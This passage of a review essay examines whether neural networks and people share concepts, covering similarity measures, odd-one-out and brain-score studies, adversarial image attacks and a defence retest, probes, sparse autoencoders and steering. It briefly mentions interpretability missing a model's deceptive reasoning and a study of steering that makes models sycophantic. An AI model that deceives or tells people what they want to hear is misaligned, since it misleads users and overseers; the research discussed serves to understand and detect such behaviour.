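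*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items and adding up to 15 million others as possible neighbours. The overlap between one image network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 using ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 using only the nearest. The lower scores are still far above chance, but over 99% of the neighbours did not match.

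Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections, which shows that a large collection does not always eliminate agreement. Some of these pairs were closely related, such as two sizes of the same language model, so shared design and data probably contributed to their scores.

The overlap between image networks and language models also held steady when Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection as it grew, which means 10,000 neighbours in a collection of a million. The two kinds of network therefore seem to agree to some extent about which 1% of a collection is most relevant to an item, but very little about which members of that 1% are closest. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is still fairly coarse.

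The trend towards greater agreement was also weaker than it first appeared. With a million possible neighbours and *k* = 10, better language models no longer agreed more with the image network. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test on 55 language models, including recent ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the earlier trend predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than their average did. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to predicting ordinary text. These tests improved only the language models and kept each image network the same, so they do not show what would happen if both improved.

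One of their results counts against the measure rather than the hypothesis. Most photographs fit many captions, and vice versa. When the researchers gave each photograph up to 11 captions, the overlap fell, even though they counted any caption of the right photograph as a match. The networks had not changed, so a low score on such data could mean only that items of one kind are more closely packed than items of the other.

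### Shared architecture

Shuffling removes agreement that arises by chance, but two networks may also agree because they process their inputs in similar ways. Comparing networks of the same design before training helps to reveal this. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did so for 14 language models, using 800 questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations:

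| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap of five nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The overlap expected by chance is only about 0.006, so chance does not explain these scores. But even an untrained network, which has random connections and has learned nothing, may produce similar activity for two questions that share many words. All the models were also *transformers*, the standard design for language models, so they combined information about the words in broadly the same way.

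Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less alike, contrary to the Platonic hypothesis, but their results do not quite establish this. Untrained models might agree about which questions have similar wording, and trained models about which have similar meanings. The trained models' lower score could then reflect a more interesting kind of agreement. Their score of 0.612 is also an average over layers that differ widely, with a CKA of about zero in the layer that first encodes the words and 0.944 in the middle layers. Still, the comparison shows that a CKA of 0.6 between two trained transformers is not, by itself, evidence that they learned the same thing.

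Design also made a difference in a study of *world models*, here meaning networks that learn to predict what a simulated environment will look like after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to predict the same environment would make networks more alike. They processed the scenes with seven existing image networks and trained a separate predictor of the same design on each network's output. The five environments included a maze, an object to push and a rope.

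Three of the seven image networks were larger versions of the one the researchers chose as a reference, and their predictors matched the reference predictor well from early in training. Two others were transformers trained by different methods, and their predictors became more like the reference predictor during training in most environments. Existing similarity between the image networks does not fully explain this, because agreement usually fell when the predictors first transformed the images and then often rose again as they learned. The remaining image network, ResNet, had an older design based on convolution, in which each unit responds to a small patch of the image. Its predictor had the lowest agreement in all five environments.

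ResNet's predictor also did much worse on some tasks, so lack of ability could explain part of the difference. But in the maze, it matched the reference less well than the predictors for the three larger versions of the reference network, even though it succeeded slightly more often than they did (76% of the time). Learning the same environment seems able to bring networks closer together, at least if their designs are similar enough. Since all seven predictors had the same design and learned from the same simulations, the study cannot show that predictors of different designs would converge.

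### Shared training data

Networks that learned from the same web pages are not independent. Koepke and colleagues find broad agreement between image networks and language models unsurprising, because both learned from overlapping material on the internet. Captions cause a further problem because people often name the kind of thing a picture shows. Two captions that mention cows will be close together in a language model partly because they share that word. If an image network also places the two photographs together, it has sorted them much as people describe them. This agreement is still informative if the image network learned without captions, but people chose its training photographs.

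Training language models on separate languages would remove some of this dependence. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, proposed comparing single-language models with the same architecture and training budget. They planned to extract interpretable features from each model and match them across languages by how their activity rises and falls together, but they reported no results.

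Such a study would be a better test of convergence than a comparison of two English models, because its models would have no training text in common. Matching features could still come from the models' shared architecture, or from the human bodies and needs that speakers of every language have. A feature for "hungry", for instance, could appear in all the models because everyone who wrote the text gets hungry.

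The amount of data matters as well as its origin. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with networks designed to represent the meanings of texts, and found more agreement about common English words than about rare ones. The researchers attribute this to networks having less evidence about rare words, which makes their representations noisier. If so, disagreement about a rare word such as "ocelot" is only weak evidence that the concept is contingent, because the networks might agree after seeing more examples.

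### What agreement survives

After these corrections, the best evidence that image networks and language models agree concerns broad categories. Koepke and colleagues examined this agreement using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. An AI system wrote captions of up to 500 words for the photographs. The researchers then ranked all pairs of items by distance in each network and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

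When the items in each class were averaged and only the classes were compared, the correlation between the image network and the language models was 0.79. The lowest correlation between two image networks was 0.94. In comparisons of individual photographs across the whole collection, language models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement found between image networks. Longer captions increased agreement up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words but made little difference after that, so missing detail in the captions probably does not account for the whole gap.

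Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share a coarse structure but organise the fine detail differently. Their result within single classes, where only fine detail matters, complicates this. There, language models agreed with image networks 77% to 85% as much as image networks agreed with each other, a higher proportion than across the whole collection. Some of the disagreement must therefore concern how items in different classes relate to each other.

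Bangachev and colleagues suggest why networks might agree about neighbours but not about distances. They treat each representation as a sum of a few attributes, plus noise. The representation of a cow, for example, might combine "animal", "horned" and "on a farm". If two networks assign the same attributes to each thing but weight them differently, things that share many attributes will be neighbours in both, but the distances between them will differ.

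To test this, they used *sparse autoencoders*, which are small networks that learn to rebuild each representation from a few features out of a large set. Image networks and language models often agreed more when compared on these features than on the original representations. Subtracting each network's average representation also increased agreement. If the explanation is right, networks may have more in common than the usual scores indicate, and some of what they share may be separate attributes. Those would be more useful to someone looking for shared concepts than a similar overall arrangement.

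The surviving agreement is weaker than the original hypothesis requires. Networks that take the same kind of input can agree quite closely, but shared design and data may explain much of that agreement. Networks that take different kinds of input agree about broad categories, but there is little evidence that they are converging on a single representation. The tests also average over hundreds or thousands of items, so they reveal little about any one concept. Two networks could score well and still disagree about which animals are cows. Researchers would need to test near misses, such as bison and water buffalo, to detect such a disagreement.

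### From similar geometry to a shared concept

Even if two networks arranged every item identically, this would not settle what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why, using a problem about minds that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a network produces the same pattern of activity whenever it processes a picture of a cow, and also when it processes a picture of a horse in poor light. We would like to say the pattern means "cow" and the network is wrong about the horse. But if a pattern means whatever produces it, this one means "cow or horse in poor light", and the network has made no mistake.

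Comparing networks does not solve the problem, because a second network might respond to the horse in the same way. The two would then agree perfectly, but we still could not tell whether they shared the concept "cow" and made the same error, or shared a different concept and made no error. Similar confusions can easily arise in practice because most photographs of cows also show grass. Two networks could group these photographs together because of the cows, the grass or both. Photographs of a cow on a beach and of a grassy field without cows would help distinguish these possibilities, but only if the researchers thought to include them.

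A related objection is that it is unclear what networks are supposed to converge on. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes the endpoint as a representation of the probabilities of events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that these probabilities are not themselves a representation, so networks' representations cannot converge on them. This is not entirely fair to Huh and colleagues, who offered one candidate, a set of similarities based on pointwise mutual information. But those similarities record only which things occur together, and things that often occur together, such as cows and grass, are not necessarily the same kind of thing.

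Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a representation does. In one family of philosophical theories, a pattern means "cow" if its function is to help the system deal with cows. Older versions held that evolution determines a pattern's function, which would exclude neural networks. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that learning can determine it too, if the pattern helps explain why the system succeeds. Researchers would therefore have to find out both which inputs produce the pattern and how later parts of the network use it.

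In a limited test of this kind, Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict, from one language model's internal activity, whether that model would answer a question correctly. When they applied the same classifier to other models, it was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. The models therefore seemed to encode a little information about correctness in a similar way. But when the researchers removed this information from a model's activity, only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers changed, depending on the questions used, so it had little effect on the models' answers.

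## Testing whether networks agree with people

Two networks could agree on how to sort a collection of animals and still sort them differently from people. Both might group animals by coat pattern, for example, and put Dalmatians with black-and-white cows. Researchers would discover this only by comparing one of the networks with people.

Researchers compare networks with people by measuring which things each treats as similar, checking whether both sort things into the same categories, and using a network's internal activity to predict brain recordings. These tests nearly always use ordinary examples, so some researchers also search for unusual ones on which a network and a person disagree.

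### Choosing the odd one out

In an odd-one-out test, people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains why the third object matters. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food. If wine replaces the table, they might pair it with the milk instead. Each object appears in many sets of three, so the answers reveal many of the ways people can group it.

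A database called THINGS contains 4.7 million of these judgements about photographs of 1,854 objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that they came from 12,340 people. To test a network, researchers find which two of the three objects it represents most similarly and count the remaining one as its choice. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. No network could match them every time, because people disagree with one another. Researchers therefore also use how consistent people are to estimate the highest match rate a network could achieve.

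*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used THINGS to test whether a model that had learned only to predict text would form human-like concepts. The researchers gave the open language model Llama 3 70B a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. After seeing 24 examples of the task, the model gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers treated the model's internal activity just before it produced the word as its representation of the concept. Starting from descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat", which have several meanings.

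They compared the model with two simpler methods. *Word vectors* give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text, and *sense vectors* give each meaning of a word its own list.

| Method | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| Word vectors | 43.5% |
| Sense vectors | 49.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.4% |
| Ceiling set by people's own consistency | 67.7% |

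The language model scored a little over halfway between chance and the ceiling, and sense vectors scored almost as high. But people had judged photographs, and the model had only descriptions. The model made the most errors where people seemed to choose by colour or texture, so some of the gap is probably due to missing information rather than a different way of grouping the same information.

The model did better when the task was less visual. Its similarity scores for pairs of words correlated with people's ratings at 0.78. When the researchers assigned each object to the category with the most similar average representation, the category matched the human label 91% of the time. They also used the model's representations to rank things on 52 scales, such as animals by speed. On 48 of those scales, the rankings correlated with people's ratings at above 0.5.

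An earlier version of the paper, *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (2025), gave the model's odd-one-out score as 63.2%, close to the ceiling. Word vectors also scored higher in that version, at 48.1%, so the researchers probably changed how they ran or scored the test. Quoting the earlier figure would greatly overstate how well the model matches people.

A model can score well on agreement with people while comparing objects on different grounds. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* summarises a study in which Du and colleagues tried to identify those grounds. They collected odd-one-out choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, which also takes images, and reduced each model's choices to 66 dimensions. They did the same with people's choices. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as being related to animals or having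 a fine-grained pattern, and overall they aligned strongly with the human ones. The method allows only positive values and favours giving each object few of them, so it can't freely mix one dimension with another. This makes the result better evidence of shared individual concepts than a high CKA score would be.

The type of question can also affect how human-like a model appears. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared the similarities that people and a language model expressed by listing features, choosing from sets of three, and rating pairs. The similarities from the model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in those from people's feature lists, while those from its pair ratings accounted for only 32%. People's answers were much more consistent across the tasks. Newer models may be more consistent, but a study would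 need more than one type of question to show it.

### How finely people and models divide things

The categories that models form broadly resemble human ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 open language models on lists that psychologists collected in the 1970s. The lists contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. The researchers grouped the items by the models' representations and compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 in their best layers. BERT-large, a small and fairly old model, scored 0.60, so matching human categories does not seem to require a large model.

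The models matched people much less well on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues measured how similar a model's representation of each item was to its representation of the category's name, and for most models the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. This test is indirect, because a model might answer correctly when asked whether robins are more typical than penguins even if its representation of "robin" is no closer to "bird". The researchers needed access to the models' internal activity, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

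They concluded that models compress information more aggressively than people do. Their measure adds two costs:

*L* = *I(X;C)* + *β* × (average spread within the groups)

Here *I(X;C)* is how much information an item's group gives about which item it is, and *β* sets the importance of keeping similar items together. The models' groups scored lower on this formula, which is better, than the human categories did, but the researchers formed the models' groups with a method designed to minimise the spread, which gave them an advantage. People's categories also have to be useful for things the formula leaves out, such as reasoning about causes.

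Word meanings allow a more direct test of how finely people and models divide things, because a dictionary can list either many narrow senses or a few broad ones. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), experts and leading language models had to choose the sense of a word. The study measured agreement using *kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

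| Senses to choose from | Two experts | An expert and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.600 | 0.551 |
| Broad | 0.805 | 0.812 |

With broad senses, a model agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. With narrow senses, it agreed slightly less well, but the experts also disagreed more with each other. Where experts cannot agree on a distinction, there may be no single human concept for a model to match.

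Models can also draw sharper distinctions than people do. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), since revised to include newer models, compared 72 people in the United States with eight language models. Each person rated 30 of 270 everyday situations, and each model rated all 270. Each situation came with an instruction naming one of 15 emotions, as in "imagine that this happened and you felt guilt", and was rated on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was. An automatic classifier then identified which of two emotions a set of ratings belonged to, with about 76% accuracy for people's ratings and 94% to 97% for the models'.

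Compared with people's ratings, the models' ratings varied less across cases of guilt and differed more between guilt and other emotions. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newest models from their families in the study, were among those that separated emotions most sharply, so greater ability had not made models more human-like in this respect.

Part of the difference could come from comparing a group of people with individual models. Fewer than four people on average rated each situation, and different people rated different situations, whereas each model rated them all. Differences in people's rating habits would therefore add variation within each emotion. The researchers report that the difference remained after they allowed for sampling noise. People also agreed about what each emotion is like on average. When the group was randomly split in half, the two halves' average ratings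 had a correlation of 0.91. People seem to share a typical idea of guilt but vary more than the models in how they apply it to particular situations.

The models were also more like one another than random groups of people were. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found a similar pattern when 105 models had to name a member of a category. On average, 69% of models gave the most common model answer, while 36% of people gave the most common human first answer. For a tree, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's. Models and people may still agree about which things are trees, since at least one person had also given 92% of the answers that models gave most often. But agreement between models can be misleading, because models and people had the same favourite answer in only five of the 14 categories with full human data.

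### Predicting brain activity

Brain recordings could in principle reveal similarities that people's choices don't show. Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023, of which 22 used roughly the following method:

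1. People read, listen to or watch something in the scanner, and the researchers run the same material through a network.
2. For each small region of the brain, the researchers find the weighted sum of the network's activity that best predicts the recording.
3. They use those weights to predict recordings that they did not use to choose them.
4. The correlation between the predicted and actual recordings is the network's *brain score*.

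The review concludes that brains and language models may share abstract structure, and that larger and more capable models tend to match the brain better. The evidence on size is mixed. In one of the studies, brain scores rose steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. In another, when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A wider network gives researchers more numbers from which to predict brain activity, which can inflate its score, just as width can inflate the measured similarity between two networks. Models trained on 100 million words matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

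Xu and colleagues also used Llama's representations of object descriptions to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs of the same objects. They succeeded across much of the visual system, but found what the model shared with people mainly in areas that respond to whole objects, faces and places. Dimensions derived from people's own odd-one-out choices accounted better for activity in areas that process simple visual features, which fits the model's difficulty with colour and texture.

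A high brain score is still weak evidence about any one concept. Researchers fit the weights to predict brain activity, so the prediction can rely on anything in the network that varies with that activity, including the network's response to the grass around a cow.

### Images found by search

Ordinary examples, however many there are, can't show whether a network agrees with people in every case. An *adversarial image* is one that somebody has changed, usually very slightly, to make a network misclassify it. In one example, a network takes an apple for a toaster, while people still see an apple.

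A simplified case shows how tiny changes can add up to a large effect. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that a barely visible change to any one of them can raise the network's score for "toaster" by 0.01. Changing every number in the direction that raises the score will increase it by about 31. Changing them in random directions will typically move the score by only about 0.6, because most of the effects cancel out. A network can therefore be robust to random noise and still be easy to fool deliberately. Real networks are more complicated, but a person with access to one can calculate which small changes would raise a given score.

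Researchers measure resistance to such changes with *robust accuracy*, the proportion of images a network still classifies correctly after an attack. They often limit the attack to changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) suggested in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that networks are easy to fool partly because they learn from single still pictures. People see objects at many distances and degrees of blur, and their eyes constantly make small movements. The researchers imitated this by having a network classify four versions of each picture together, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour.

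They also found that an attack on a network's final answer often had little effect on its earlier layers. When an altered picture of a dog made the network answer "car", the middle layers still mostly responded as they would to a dog. The researchers therefore took a classification from each of many layers and combined them so that no single one could dominate.

### Mistakes that make sense to people

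When Fort and Lakshminarayanan searched for changes to a picture that would alter this network's answer, the results often made sense. A cloud became a mountain when the search added a dark outline and left the white areas as snow. An elephant became a dinosaur by turning green and spiky, and an extra edge divided a pear into what looked like two apples. For these examples, the researchers allowed changes of up to 128 on the 255-point scale, 16 times the usual limit. The pictures had clearly changed, and a person might have changed their answer too.

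They proposed that if successful attacks on a network usually look meaningful to people, the network will also have high robust accuracy. Their results seemed to confirm this, but Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues got very different results with a stronger attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). Both teams used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

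| Test | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, standard attack on three combined networks | 72% | 48% |
| Retest of one network, no attack | 89% | 64% |
| Retest of one network, standard attack | 62% | 48% |
| Retest of one network, stronger attack | 11% | 14% |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the network's randomness and its way of combining layers had mostly hidden its weaknesses by making it hard for the standard attack to calculate which changes would help. Zhang's team instead designed their changes against a simpler version that took a plain average of the layers, and they averaged over many rounds of random noise. The same changes then fooled the original network.

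The first version of the retest had its own error, which let the attack exceed the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the network's designers, found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), he argued that attacks within the limit often make changes that fit human perception. The corrected retest found that only some did. It also cited an earlier defence that produced meaningful-looking changes but resisted attacks poorly, so such changes do not prove that a network is robust.

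### Two readings of the multi-resolution study

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses the original study as an example of how a concept can be both convergent and contingent. On the optimistic reading, any suitable network can learn human-like concepts of mountains and elephants from pictures on the internet, without being shown how human vision works. On the other reading, the network in the study learned these concepts only because its designers made it classify pictures consistently at several scales. Standard networks trained on similar pictures learned concepts that match ours on ordinary photographs, but a determined search finds cases where they don't. The post raises the concern that an AI system's concept of "good" could be fragile in the same way.

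The retest weakens both readings, because the network's concepts were less human-like than they first appeared. Large image changes that alter the network's answers still often look meaningful, but even this may not depend on the network's design. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also got recognisable pictures from ordinary classifiers by building up each change at several resolutions at once, which constrained the search without altering the networks.

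This partly supports the first reading, since ordinary networks evidently contain enough information about how things look to guide the drawing of a recognisable picture. But a network may also classify as apples some patterns that look like noise to us. Its concept would then cover the apples that people recognise and many things that no person would include. The concept would usually work well until a person or an automatic process searched for the most apple-like picture possible.

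Human concepts may also depend on having enough time to look. Fort and Lakshminarayanan mention a 2018 study in which adversarial images partly fooled people who saw them only very briefly. They speculate that a longer look protects people by giving them several slightly different views. If so, many animals and robots that move around may also get the varied views that keep our visual concepts stable, though standard image classifiers do not. The multi-resolution experiments were a small test of this idea, using tiny photographs and classifiers from 2024.

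### What a test of one concept needs

A researcher who wants to say that a network has our concept "cow" should start with ordinary cases, including cows of many breeds, horses and other farm animals, shown against backgrounds that do not reveal the answer. The network should give consistent answers to different types of question, such as naming the animal and choosing the odd one out. The researcher should compare how often the network agrees with people to how often people agree with one another, and compare the network's score to that of a much simpler method. Llama's odd-one-out result, for example, looks less impressive next to the score for sense vectors.

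For borderline cases, such as water buffalo, young calves and realistic statues, the researcher needs to know how many people give each answer, not only which answer the majority gives. If 60% of people call a water buffalo a cow, a network that confidently calls every water buffalo a cow agrees with the majority but treats an uncertain case as a clear one. The results on emotions suggest that recent language models may be prone to this mistake. A fair standard, taken from the study of word senses, is whether the network disagrees with a person more than another person would.

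The researcher has to search for the remaining cases. They start with a picture of a cow and look for the smallest change that changes the network's answer. They also start from other pictures, or from a blank one, and look for the picture that the network scores highest as a cow. People who do not know the purpose of the search then say what they see. If their answers change when the network's do, the concepts still match. For a language model, the researcher could search descriptions of situations in the same way.

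Researchers must adapt the search to the network they are testing, since a standard attack missed most of the multi-resolution classifier's weaknesses. Another team should check that the changes stay within the stated limit. Even a careful search that finds no disagreement supports only a limited claim, such as "this network and these people agree about cows in ordinary photographs, and this method found no exceptions among changes of this size".

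## Looking for human concepts inside a network

A network can identify cows as people do even if no single quantity inside it stands for "cow". Its answers could come from thousands of small contributions that we can't interpret individually. To follow the network's reasoning, or to give it a goal in human terms, we need to find a part of its activity that functions as the concept.

### The argument from word meanings

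Wentworth and Lorell hoped that a precise account of word meanings, which nobody yet has, would tell interpretability researchers what to look for in a network and help them recognise what they find. They reason that words must refer to latent variables that two minds can match, because people match word meanings across minds every day. If the model of solid objects were roughly right, for example, researchers could check whether a network uses the concepts "teacup" and "free fall", and perhaps calculate how closely its versions match ours.

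The weakest step in the argument is the one from people to networks, because words show which concepts people can match with each other, but a network might organise things differently. The theory of natural latents could support this step, since its guarantee does not depend on a learner's design, but so far it covers few everyday words.

A commenter on the proposal pointed out that we don't know exactly what we mean by a network's internal concepts either. A translation could score well on some measure and still miss deceptive reasoning. The commenter suggested a demanding standard, under which someone who fully understood a network could reproduce all its abilities from the translation alone, including those that never appeared in tests.

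The same commenter asked why ordinary English could not represent the concepts, since a listener can put whatever they understood back into words. Wentworth replied that this would not explain how the toddler picks out a second cow. He was right about toddlers, but an interpretability researcher may not need to explain how a concept arose. It might be enough to label a language model's activity directly with words, without a theory of what words refer to. One group did this in 2026, and its results are described below.

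The commenter also raised a limitation of labels, which is that a single word does not make a claim. Someone who shouts "Ball!" could be warning you that a ball is about to hit your head or reminding you that you left one at the court. Similarly, finding "ball" in a network would not show what the network represents about the ball.

### A procedure for one concept

Wentworth and Lorell's argument suggests a way to look for a concept in a particular network:

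1. Choose the concept and fix the sense of the word.
2. Work out what the concept implies about the network's activity.
3. Find a candidate, meaning a pattern of activity that seems to match.
4. Test the candidate on cases unlike those that led to it.
5. Change the candidate and see whether the network's behaviour changes as the concept implies.
6. Do the same with other concepts and with random patterns, to see whether they perform just as well.

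Researchers already do most of this. The proposal adds a prediction about structure. Suppose a network has learned to predict videos, some of which show a teacup moving around a kitchen. If the cup's shape is a natural latent, some quantity in the network should stay nearly the same while the cup moves and turns, and a researcher should be able to recover it from either an early or a late part of the video. Once the researcher knows this quantity, the early frames should give little more help in predicting how the cup will look much later.

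The colour of the kitchen wall would pass the same test. The researcher therefore also needs videos of the same cup in other kitchens and of other cups in the same kitchen. Even then, the candidate would represent only the shape of one cup. The theory makes no prediction about the category "teacup" until someone specifies how to compare shapes.

For most words, we can so far predict only informally how a quantity that represents the word should behave. If a cat is behind a tree, a quantity that represents "behind" should change when the camera moves to the other side of the tree, even if the cat and the tree stay still. One that represents "contaminate" should depend on which liquid someone wanted to use. A quantity that ignores these differences doesn't represent the human concept, even if it separates ordinary examples well.

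### Finding a candidate with a probe

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. To build one for "cow", a researcher runs photographs with and without cows through the network and records the activity *h₁*, *h₂*, … of the units in one layer. The researcher then looks for weights *w₁*, *w₂*, … and a constant *b* that make this score positive for cows and negative for everything else:

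score = *w₁h₁* + *w₂h₂* + … + *b*

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and moving along it raises the score. A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activity for other pictures from the average activity for pictures of cows.

A probe can fit its examples even when the layer does not represent the concept. If a layer has 4,096 units and the researcher has 1,000 photographs, some set of weights will almost always separate the photographs into the researcher's two groups perfectly, even if the researcher assigned them by tossing a coin. Researchers therefore judge a probe on examples they did not use to fit it.

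Testing a probe on new examples does not help if they share a flaw with the old ones. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) built a probe to distinguish what people wrote after an instruction designed to evoke gratitude from what they wrote after a baseline instruction. The probe was right every time on new examples, at every layer considered. But each example included the instruction, and the two groups of texts also differed in topic, so the probe could have succeeded without detecting gratitude. The researchers recognised this and had deliberately kept the differences because they wanted to imitate the whole effect of the instruction.

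A probe may also fail outside the kind of text used to build it. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes for eight emotions, including frustration and desperation, built from 10,000 short stories. They were 99.3% accurate on held-out stories. The researchers then applied them to a model's activity while it worked on tasks. This assumes that a model's activity when it reads about a frustrated person resembles its activity when it keeps failing at a task, an assumption the paper acknowledges.

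Tests on new cases are most informative when they remove an easy clue. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, noted that studies of emotion in language models had used texts with explicit emotion words, so they might only have found a detector for words like "devastated". Keeman tested six models on texts without such words. The study distinguishes detecting that a text is emotional from identifying which emotion it expresses, because a probe could do the first well without capturing the concept of any particular emotion.

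*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) uses a model's activity on nine short stories to derive a direction for *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant something is. This direction ranked a positive text above a negative one more than 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the researchers replaced the stories' content words with invented ones but kept the grammar, the figure fell to about 52%, close to the 51% or so for random directions. The original direction must therefore have depended on what the stories were about. The same method did not work well for *arousal*, how excited or calm someone is, which suggests that it does not produce a convincing direction for every concept.

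### Finding a candidate with a sparse autoencoder

A probe can find only a concept that the researcher has already thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d₁*, *d₂*, … and rebuilds each pattern of activity *h* from a few of them. Each *feature* is one of these directions, and its strength *f* is zero for most inputs. A common version learns by minimising:

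‖*h* − (*f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + …)‖² + *λ*(*f₁* + *f₂* + …)

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second penalises using many features, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "cow".

The network's activity may not determine which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose a layer has only two units, and their activity for a picture of a cow is (3, 4). One dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), which researchers call "animal", and (0, 1), which they call "on a farm". With strengths of 3 and 4, these rebuild the activity exactly. Another dictionary might contain the direction (0.6, 0.8), which they call "cow" and which does the same with a strength of 5. The penalty for this picture is lower with the second dictionary, since 5 is less than 3 + 4. But a dictionary has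 limited space, and the first might do better for a collection with few cows. The researchers could then find the concept "cow" with one collection of pictures and not with another, although the network was the same.

In practice, autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting values. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity but not a definitive list of what the model uses. This could also partly explain why teams that mapped the same AI in 2024 and 2025 reported different results.

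Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used about 16,000 features for one model and 131,000 for another. A larger dictionary has room for finer distinctions, so a concept that is a single feature in a smaller dictionary may be several features in a larger one.

These results give Wentworth and Lorell's argument some support. The penalty on using many features reflects a guess about what concepts are like, but that guess is not specific enough to pick out one dictionary. A better account of human concepts might help researchers choose between two dictionaries that rebuild the activity equally well. Until then, they should at least check that a feature reappears when they retrain the autoencoder.

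### Changing the candidate

A network may contain information that it does not use. To test whether it uses a direction, researchers *steer* the network by adding a multiple of the direction to its activity as it runs, or *ablate* the direction by removing the activity along it. If the direction represents "cow", steering should affect how the network describes an animal but not its grammar or arithmetic.

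*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that the model had developed an internal representation of the board, and that changing this representation changed the model's behaviour. The review also notes that a match between a network's activity and something in the world does not prove that the activity represents it. Intervening on the activity reduces this doubt by showing that it affects the network's behaviour, but can still leave several interpretations open.

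One reason is that a direction can combine several concepts. *The Geometry of Yes* investigates why steering a model towards positive emotions makes it more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. An obvious explanation is that the direction for positive emotion overlaps with one for compliance. The paper separates the two directions in two open models and tests what is left of each. Steering with the rest of the compliance direction made the models less sycophantic. Someone who had tested only the original compliance direction could easily have concluded that compliance makes models more sycophantic.

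Control concepts help reveal overlaps like this. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added a "pain" direction to a model's activity and also prepared directions for joy, anger, calm, the ocean, bread and music, all of the same strength. It measured the overlap between directions by their *cosine*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the pain direction had a cosine of 0.24 with joy and 0.16 with anger. It had no overlap with calm and almost none with the ocean, bread or music (0.03 or less). Oddly, pain was closer to joy than to anger. Perhaps part of the "pain" direction represents strong feeling in general, in which case an effect of steering with it might have little to do with pain.

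### Emotions and semantic primes

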